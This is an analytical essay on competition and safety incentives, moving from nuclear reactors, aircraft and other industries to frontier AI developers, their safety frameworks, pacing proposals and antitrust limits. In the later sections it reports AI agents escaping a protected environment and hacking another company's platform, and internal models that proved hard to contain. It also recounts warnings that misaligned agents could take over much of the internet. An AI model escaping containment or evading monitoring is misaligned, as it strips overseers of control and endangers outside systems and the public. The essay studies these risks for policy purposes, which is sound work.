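Until the late 1990s, utilities owned most US nuclear reactors, and regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. As states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

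Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare the reactors that changed hands with those that stayed under price regulation. A summary by Hausman (2014) for the London School of Economics lists the measures of safety:

- unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- serious enforcement actions by the regulator
- workers' exposure to radiation

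All four fell at the reactors that utilities had sold, relative to other reactors. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. In a 2011 draft, Hausman had concluded only that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased".

The reactors also produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked the industry's changes to a 10% rise in operating efficiency, worth about $2.5 billion a year. Most of the gain came from fewer and shorter shutdowns.

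A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of profit whenever it stops. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reactor produces 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity an hour, and that each megawatt-hour costs $20 to produce and sells for $50. The owner earns $720,000 a day from the reactor and loses $21.6 million in a 30-day shutdown. A $1 million repair that lowers the chance of such a shutdown from 20% to 10% saves $2.16 million on average, so the owner should pay for it. If regulators let a utility recover 90% of the loss from its customers, the repair would save the utility only $216,000, and the utility would have no financial reason to make it.

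This explains how an owner that cares only about profit might still become more careful. But some of the improvement may have come from the new owners' experience rather than from competition. By 2011 the three largest companies controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity, and a company with many reactors can apply what it learns at one to the rest.

The claim that safety improved is also disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). There is still no clear sign that competition made these reactors less safe, but the evidence that it made them safer is weak.

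### When reliability and safety come apart

An owner that wants to keep a reactor running will fix faults that would stop it. It has less reason to fix a fault in an emergency system that matters only after something else has gone wrong, especially if the repair requires a shutdown. The regulator gives the owner more reason to make that repair by threatening to close an unsafe plant for much longer. Hausman warns that the US result depends on this threat and might not hold under weaker regulation.

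The 737 MAX had hidden faults of this kind. Airlines flew it with an inoperable sensor warning, which Boeing did not plan to fix until 2020. After regulators grounded the aircraft, Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each of its 34 MAXs, so an airline has a strong reason to want an aircraft that regulators will allow to fly. But Boeing made an estimated $12 million to $15 million on each MAX it delivered, and extra testing before launch would have delayed that income. Reliability and safety are more likely to go together once a product is earning money than while its maker is hurrying to finish it.

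The owner's and the public's interests in safety can also diverge when an accident causes more damage than the owner can pay for. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, contrast two nuclear accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 showed that an accident could cost a reactor's owner more than it cost the public, so an owner would have good reason to prevent another like it. Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union in 1986, caused enormous damage outside the plant. US law required reactor owners to share the cost of insuring against large accidents through equal payments, so making a reactor safer did not reduce its owner's payment. Dubin and Rothwell found that basing the payments on each reactor's risk would improve safety.

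When one reactor fails, the owners of other reactors also suffer. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the Three Mile Island accident as a natural experiment because it led to a sudden and permanent tightening of safety regulation across the US industry. Like China's dairies, every nuclear company had an interest in the others' safety, although the additional cost came from regulators rather than customers.

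A reactor that will close next year has little future profit to protect, so its owner may skip repairs that would have been worthwhile a decade earlier. Hausman expects the regulator to matter most at such plants. An owner's size and profits will not make it careful with a plant it is about to close unless an accident there would damage the rest of its business.

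## Which findings should carry over to AI developers

Competition lowered safety in some industries and did little harm in others, so the conditions in each industry are a better guide to AI than an average across them. The table lists who did worse and better in each case, though competition was not always the cause.

| Case | Who cut safety or quality | Who did not, or did so less | Could buyers see it? | Who bore the harm | How closely an inspector watched |
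|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Scientists who feared a rival | Publicly funded genomics groups | Yes, after publication | Scientists who redid the work | An archive scored every structure |
| New drugs | Companies that withheld trial results | The same companies, when designing trials | No | Patients | Closely for trial design, hardly at all for publication |
| Generic drugs | Makers with many rivals | Brand-name makers | No | Patients | Loosely, especially abroad |
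| Trucking | Some new companies, especially those hiding a bad record | Large, established companies | Hardly | Mostly other road users | Rarely |
| Restaurants before grade cards | Independents and some franchisees | Chains | Hardly | Diners | Regularly, but without fines |
| Chicken plants | Plants that barely passed or failed | Plants with demanding buyers | Large buyers could | Diners | Regularly, but with weak penalties |
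| Chinese dairies | Suppliers to a well-known brand | Firms with clean milk | No | Infants, and other dairies | Too loosely to prevent the fraud |
| The 737 MAX | Boeing, under pressure from Airbus | No comparison | No | Passengers and crew | The FAA relied partly on Boeing's employees |
| Airlines | Unprofitable ones, or those near their profit target | Airlines doing unusually well | No | Passengers and crew | Perhaps most closely at large airlines |
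| Nuclear plants | No clear sign that anyone did | Companies that bought plants from utilities | No | Owners, and the public in a severe accident | Very closely |

Size and reputation don't reliably predict whether a company will invest in safety. Restaurant chains were cleaner than independents, but Boeing and Merck also had a great deal to lose and still had serious safety failures. Inspection explains more. The drug companies are the best example, because the same companies kept up the work that the FDA examined and neglected the duty that it hardly enforced, so differences in management or wealth can't be the reason.

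### Which kinds of safety customers can see

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, sorts AI accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and by whether they are small and frequent or rare and very costly. These accidents range from a chatbot giving a customer slightly wrong advice to a model copying itself to outside servers during testing and committing several major cybercrimes.

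Trout expects competition to reduce small, frequent accidents. Banks, for example, are reluctant to trust their most important work to a model that invents facts, so a developer that solved this problem would win customers. Preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't win customers, because they can't tell whether the developer's efforts succeeded or were even necessary.

There is little direct evidence for this difference. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI, about as many researchers wanted it to have more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". This may mean researchers think developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular, or it may only reflect the wording. Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes,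 although the company did not fund the research.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compared AI with aviation software. Consumers can't directly evaluate how safe aviation software is, and they expected this to be even harder with complex AI models because neural networks' decisions are hard to explain.

### Is competition the problem, or harm to outsiders?

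Allan Dafoe, one of the researchers behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has argued that intense competition pushes people to cut corners whenever safety reduces performance. In an online discussion, a critic replied that competition often has the opposite effect, as when makers of cars and baby products advertise safety because customers will pay for it. The critic argued that competition makes AI less safe because AI can harm people other than its developers and their customers, and that there would be much less to worry about if it endangered only those two groups.

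Another participant objected that car makers had taken decades to make seat belts standard. The critic answered that customers hadn't wanted them, since only 2% of Ford buyers had paid $27 for the option. In the critic's view, competition had given customers the less safe cars they asked for.

Dafoe agreed that competition rewards safety that helps a company win, and said the concern was about safety that doesn't. But Dafoe did not accept that the problem arises only when outsiders are harmed. A competitor may rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up. This pressure is strongest when rivals are level, because a little extra effort can then decide who wins. It is weak when luck decides the outcome or one competitor is far ahead.

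Both accounts predict that developers will do too little work on catastrophic risks. They differ over dangers that fall mainly on the developer or its customers, where the critic's argument works only if customers can recognise the danger. Competition contributed to the 737 MAX's faults even though they endangered customers of the airlines that bought it, because neither the passengers nor the pilots knew about them.

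### Who pays when a model causes harm

US courts have not resolved when a developer is liable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated lawsuits that eight state attorneys general announced on the same day in October. Many of the claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled.

Liability to outsiders is particularly uncertain. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the attack was unforeseeable and that it had no legal duty to alert anyone. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants to make both developers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally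 liable for misuse. This is still a proposal, so a developer can't yet be sure that it would have to pay for an attack on a stranger.

Even a clear duty to pay damages has little effect on a company that can't afford them. Suppose a developer has assets of $1 billion and a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but the developer can lose only $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. A test that halves the risk prevents $100 million of expected harm and saves the developer $5 million. If the test costs $20 million, the developer has no financial reason to run it.

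Trout considered which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On mid-2025 figures, Google and Meta clearly could, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money from investors. Their positions may have changed since, but the comparison suggests that liability will restrain a second-tier developer less unless a rich parent company backs it.

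As in the franchise value argument, a company's owners also lose its future profits if it fails. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the effect of this on safety depends on what is most likely to bankrupt the company. If the main threat is an accident, the company takes extra care, sometimes more than is efficient. If the main threat is a lack of profit, it takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups fear falling behind more than they fear a rare disaster.

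### Why insurers do little to reward careful developers

An insurer could correct this by charging careful developers less. In the example above, full coverage priced by risk would cost about $200 million without the test and $100 million with it, so the $20 million test would pay for itself.

Insurers are mostly withdrawing from AI coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 US insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. A few specialist insurers cover AI and ask how a customer manages it, but their policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million.

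Allen gives two main reasons. Insurers have no accepted standards for telling a careful user of AI from a careless one. They also rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent, as house fires are, but a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once.

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is 1.5% of the $20 billion in Trout's test, and Semafor reported that even this figure was disputed. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

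Contracts determine who bears some of the remaining losses. Allen writes that AI suppliers cap their liability, which leaves losses above the cap to the businesses that use their models and eventually to consumers. But according to Sellers, Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, so developers do not always pass the risk on.

### Whether one accident hurts every developer

After the melamine scandal, buyers punished even Chinese dairies that had sold clean milk. AI developers may be starting to face similar blame for one another's failures, though so far the evidence comes from lawsuits rather than sales. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. They allege that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a protected environment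 in July and hacked another company's platform, and that several developers then began investigating similar events.

The incidents in the opening paragraph of the groups' complaint appear to involve only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, yet all five developers have to answer it. The state attorneys general, however, sued only OpenAI. Legal blame therefore sometimes spreads to other developers, but neither example shows whether customers will also leave developers that had no accident.

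### How liability and competition set safety together

If buyers can see how safe a product is and harm grows in proportion to sales, neither liability nor the number of rivals changes its safety. Daughety and Reinganum examine what happens when a company has to pay for safety research before it sells anything, as AI developers largely do. The research costs the same however many customers the company has, so a monopolist keeps adding to it until

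units sold × saving per unit from a little more safety = cost of that extra safety.

Suppose a $50 million programme of safety research prevents $1 of expected harm per customer. The programme is worth $100 million to a developer with 100 million customers but only $20 million to one with 20 million, so only the larger developer should pay for it. Adding firms to the market therefore lowers safety, because each firm sells less. The firms in the model are identical, but the same arithmetic suggests that a market leader has more reason to invest than a smaller follower.

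Competition can also raise safety, because a safer product takes customers from its rivals. As products become more alike, safety in the model first falls, then rises once this effect is strong enough. When there are many firms or their products are very similar, firms may spend more on safety than is best for society. These findings depend on customers noticing which product is safer, so they apply much better to a chatbot's reliability than to tests for dangerous capabilities.

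When harm grows faster than use, a firm can choose more safety if it is not liable for the harm. Suppose a customer who uses *q* units suffers harm of *h*(*x*)*q*², where *x* is the level of safety. A liable firm pays that amount. Without liability, the customer considers the harm from the last unit, 2*h*(*x*)*q*, and will pay that much less for every unit. The firm then loses 2*h*(*x*)*q*² in revenue, twice what it would pay if liable, so it chooses more safety at the same level of sales.

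This result reverses if customers can't see safety at all, because a firm without liability then has no reason to spend anything on it. Daughety and Reinganum review a model by Baumann and Friehe in which the best policy for hidden safety is to make firms pay more than the harm they cause. With *n* firms, each pays the harm multiplied by 1 + 1/(*n* + 1), or 125% of the harm when there are three. In another model they review, by Baniak and Grajzl, customers know only the industry's average safety. Each firm's precautions then partly benefit its rivals, so without liability all firms take too few.

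The survey's main models leave out harm to third parties, where AI's most serious risks lie. Research on pollution might help here, but its results conflict. Trout cites a 1986 study by Farber and Martin that linked more concentrated industries to greater investment in pollution control, and later work that contradicted it. There is therefore no good basis for assuming that having fewer AI developers would better protect third parties.

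### How a weak rule can lower safety

AI developers face much less inspection than nuclear plants do. Allen describes existing US regulation as thin, although the White House Accord provides for safety audits. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a light rule can be worse than none.

In one theoretical model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Both can invest in the AI's safety and performance, and they share the revenue. The developer invests first and can predict how the specialist will respond.

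Suppose, with invented numbers, that without regulation the developer brings safety to 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. If the developer stopped at 3, the specialist would raise safety only to 7, and both would lose revenue. The government then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 8. Now the developer can stop at 3, because the law requires the specialist to make up the difference. The developer saves money, but the product's safety falls from 10 to 8.

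Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and find that it occurs only when the required level is no higher than the market would have reached without the rule. It can happen when the rule applies to the specialist or to both companies, but not when it applies to the developer alone. Suitably strong standards for both companies can raise safety and make both better off, because each can invest knowing that the other must contribute.

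The model has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't show whether a leader or a follower would take more advantage of a weak rule. It also assumes that the specialist builds on the developer's safety work. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can instead damage its safeguards, especially if its weights are open. A rule that covers only the companies using such models would then be an even poorer substitute for safety work by the developer.

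### Six predictions

Findings from the other industries suggest six predictions about AI developers. As in those industries, raw counts of reported incidents would be a poor test of any of these predictions.

1. Under time pressure, developers of every rank will cut tests for rare harms to outsiders before they cut work on faults that customers notice. Developers that repeatedly released less reliable products in order to finish tests for dangerous capabilities would contradict this. It is the safest of the six predictions, because it needs no assumption about who is ahead.

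2. Second-tier developers will publish fewer safety tests and use weaker safeguards than frontier developers did for models of similar capability. The records of new trucking companies and independent restaurants point this way, as does the cost of safety research per customer. The prediction fails if second-tier developers match what the frontier developers did at the same level of capability. Matching it should be easier for them, since they can copy published methods.

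3. A frontier developer will delay releases for safety more often, and for longer, when its lead is wide. Askell and colleagues note that in a race with no finish line, a larger gap gives the leader less incentive to trade safety for speed. Delays that were just as long when a rival was close would count against this. So would a leader that used a wide lead only to release more products.

4. A developer just behind the frontier will weaken its own safeguards more often than one far behind. The industries disagree here. Weightlifters just outside the medals and airlines close to their profit targets took the most risk or had the most accidents, but another study of airlines found more accidents as profits fell. If most of the weakening happens at developers that are far behind, this prediction is wrong. It concerns changes at each developer, so a distant follower could still have the weakest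 safeguards overall.

5. When one developer openly drops a safeguard, close rivals will weaken theirs within a year, whether they are ahead or behind. This rests mainly on the race experiment, in which a rival's last move predicted risk-taking better than position did. Rivals that kept or strengthened the same safeguard would contradict it. If they all weakened it at once after a change in the law, that would not support it.

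6. After accidents that damage the whole industry's reputation, frontier developers will support binding safety rules more than second-tier developers will. They have more sales to lose from a rival's accident, but they can also profit from rules that smaller companies struggle to afford. Equal support from second-tier developers, or opposition from most frontier developers, would contradict the prediction.

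## What the leading AI developers have done

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all at the frontier in late 2026, and none had a secure lead. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, when only selected users could access it. Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it ranked Google's newest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official who said in March that there were at least five frontier developers and that one overtook another on some test every week.

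Commercial success may last longer than first place in a ranking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged that Anthropic was winning the race in September because it was beating OpenAI and had posted two profitable quarters.

Rankings also leave out unreleased models, so a company can't be sure whether it is ahead. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that within days of launching Astra, OpenAI had an unreleased model that was more powerful.

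The leading developers have a great deal to lose. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's planned public offering implied a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

But those valuations depend on speed. Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that the companies must keep producing better models to justify such prices and keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight ones. Franchise value gives a developer a reason to test carefully only if investors and customers will stay despite the delay that testing causes.

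### Google and Anthropic, behind and ahead

Comparing each company with itself at different times, as the bank and airline studies did, partly separates its position from its founders' beliefs.

Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not offer it widely. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google executives had told employees the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. A month later, the New York Times described Google's plans to speed up its safety reviews and "recalibrate" the risk it would accept.

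Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that one employee who tested Bard had called it a pathological liar, and that the head of AI governance had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. She replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the evaluation.

Google's change fits the idea that a company with a reputation to protect is careful until a rival threatens its business. However, ChatGPT had shown that the public would forgive a chatbot's errors, so Google may simply have learned that the risk to its reputation was smaller than it had feared.

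Google did not become as cautious again once it caught up. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. The model went to the top of a popular ranking. In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks. But its rivals are now only weeks behind, so it has not regained the comfortable position it seemed to hold in 2021.

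Anthropic finished the first version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. In September 2023, when it was behind OpenAI, it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It loosened that commitment in February 2026, when its rivals were close. Two months later it restricted access to a model with unusual hacking ability.

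Anthropic made its strictest promise while it was behind, and held back models when it had something its rivals had not released. Its competitive position could help explain both decisions. A company gives up little by promising to stop at a dangerous level of capability when its models are far from that level, and it loses less by waiting when nobody else has the product. Still, two decisions by one company are weak evidence, and Anthropic's founders might have made the same choices from any position.

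Amodei argues that a company such as Anthropic can start a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices work, so that rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. To encourage this, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down that it was the reason. He thinks this strategy works best for the company in the lead, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

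Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if even the best current practices are inadequate, improving everyone's practices a little does not make up for speeding everyone up. Amodei accepts that a company can influence its rivals from second place, which weakens the argument for trying to lead.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Each of the three developers has published a safety framework with a provision that depends on what other developers do:

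| Developer and version | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google's own adoption may depend on theirs |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic believes it leads and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic will delay development |

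In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

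The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the provision also lets the least careful developer influence the others, even if it isn't a leader, as long as its model is capable enough to be dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 if it judged the added risk to be small, and it would still be more protective than the rival.

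TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced its earlier promise to stop development with a commitment to delay it if the company both considers itself the leader and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. In the revised policy's introduction, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

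This is close to what race models recommend, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it is the leader. When rivals keep their best models secret, a company under pressure to release can sincerely conclude that it may be behind.

The three provisions appeared within about a year of one another. The developers may have copied their rivals, as players did in the race experiment, or each may have responded separately to closer competition. The timing alone cannot show that one provision led to the next.

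### Restraint that cost something

Developers can publish safety frameworks at little expense, so decisions that lose them money or time are better evidence of their willingness to invest in safety. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

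A seven-month lead is wide enough that a developer should be able to delay a release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It therefore gave up about two months of wider sales, although the lost sales might have been smaller than that suggests if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

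Mythos is also an imperfect basis for comparing leaders with followers, because only the company with the most dangerous model has to decide whether to be the first to release a model that capable. A rival that reaches the same capability seven months later faces an easier choice, since organisations have had time to repair their software. Releasing its model freely would not necessarily mean that the rival was less careful than the leader.

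Companies also keep some models for internal use. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far stronger than their public ones, and that the stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). A company that keeps such a model internal loses revenue but protects the public from misuse. This does not protect the public if the model escapes the company's control, and the company can still use the model to speed up its own research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

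OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during the summer. Curi and colleagues report that the company then paused parts of its frontier development. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it continued to raise private money.

### Signs of haste

The hack also led to more damaging reports about OpenAI. According to Basu, the New York Times revealed that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Testers had already complained about time pressure. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating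 them. As with the breakthrough drugs, a shorter test is not always worse, but in this case the testers themselves objected.

There is also less reassuring evidence about Anthropic. In October, METR published a review of part of the company's August risk report. METR tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) had been low as of July. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

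A company that is safe because its product is still weak will become less safe as the product improves, unless its precautions improve as fast. However, Anthropic gave METR the material it needed to criticise the company, even though a developer that shared nothing would have looked better.

Some employees think all the leading developers are moving too fast. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing both it and OpenAI of racing toward AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported the warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said he thought Anthropic was trying its best. If he is right about both the danger and Anthropic's efforts, good intentions at a leading company have not been enough to produce a safe pace.

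### Proposals to slow down together

*Pacing* means slowing capability development so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. It appealed to governments on the grounds that competition put each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

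On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face hack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two would now be useful because current models are capable enough for researchers to study the problems that matter. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were not capable enough.

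The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, while accepting that compliance would be hard to verify.

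Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with such evaluators. Competition matters most in the second step. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. He describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors would also make restraint expensive, as they showed that week when shares in AI companies fell.

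The US government was unwilling to give that assurance. A few days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said America could not pause because China would not. President Trump later repeated that he would not slow AI down.

In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

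OpenAI made a different proposal on November 30. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on a series of capability limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

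Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure four days later and offered to cooperate, but criticised the choice of measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it. They might also shift effort to reinforcement learning, training by trial and error that can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. Truck drivers responded similarly to electronic logging devices, obeying the limit on hours but driving less safely.

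### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of protection that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop it from hacking other systems.
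2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the results.

The third layer resembles Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, which suggests that one developer's commitment can help raise the standard for others. But an auditor who visits to assess the controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day.

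The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties or limit on speed, and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

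Experience in other industries suggests that such an agreement will be weak. Drug companies followed the rules the FDA checked but neglected one it hardly enforced. Under this agreement, AI developers choose their own auditors, and nobody can fine them for ignoring the findings.

The Accord also doesn't address development speed, which matters because developers might race harder if audits made safety research more productive. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, this would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

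A voluntary promise to slow down would do little better in the same model unless everyone kept it. If one of three developers cut its research to the level that would be best for all of them, its rivals would still devote 35% of their computing power to capability research, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if all three slowed down. These figures depend on assumed risks, but they explain why a leader might sincerely want a binding rule and still refuse to act alone.

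### Does antitrust law prevent joint restraint?

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release better products more slowly could easily count as one, and customers who win a case can recover three times their losses. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a related safety argument from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it feared low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that restraints on competition cannot be defended on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous.

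The legal risk for AI developers is real. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed within ten days of Amodei's September essay. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. They would have to show an agreement, and several chief executives publicly supporting the same essay is not necessarily one.

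AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies want to protect their market rather than the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest ways to organise safety talks without an exemption.

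Much safety work does not need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. He describes several legal routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance weighs the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against their harm to competition. Under that approach, developers could probably share test methods or reports of dangerous behaviour. An agreement to limit the computing power each uses for research is much closer to a limit on output.

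Lawyers disagree about how much safety cooperation antitrust law allows. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation or agencies should issue clearer guidance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes both legislation and guidance. Guidance would be quicker, but it might not stop private lawsuits like the one in September.

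Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint limit on the pace of AI development, but it explains little of what developers have done so far. It does not stop a company from testing a model for longer, and it did not stop Anthropic from restricting Mythos. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with one another.

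### Are the leaders protecting their lead?

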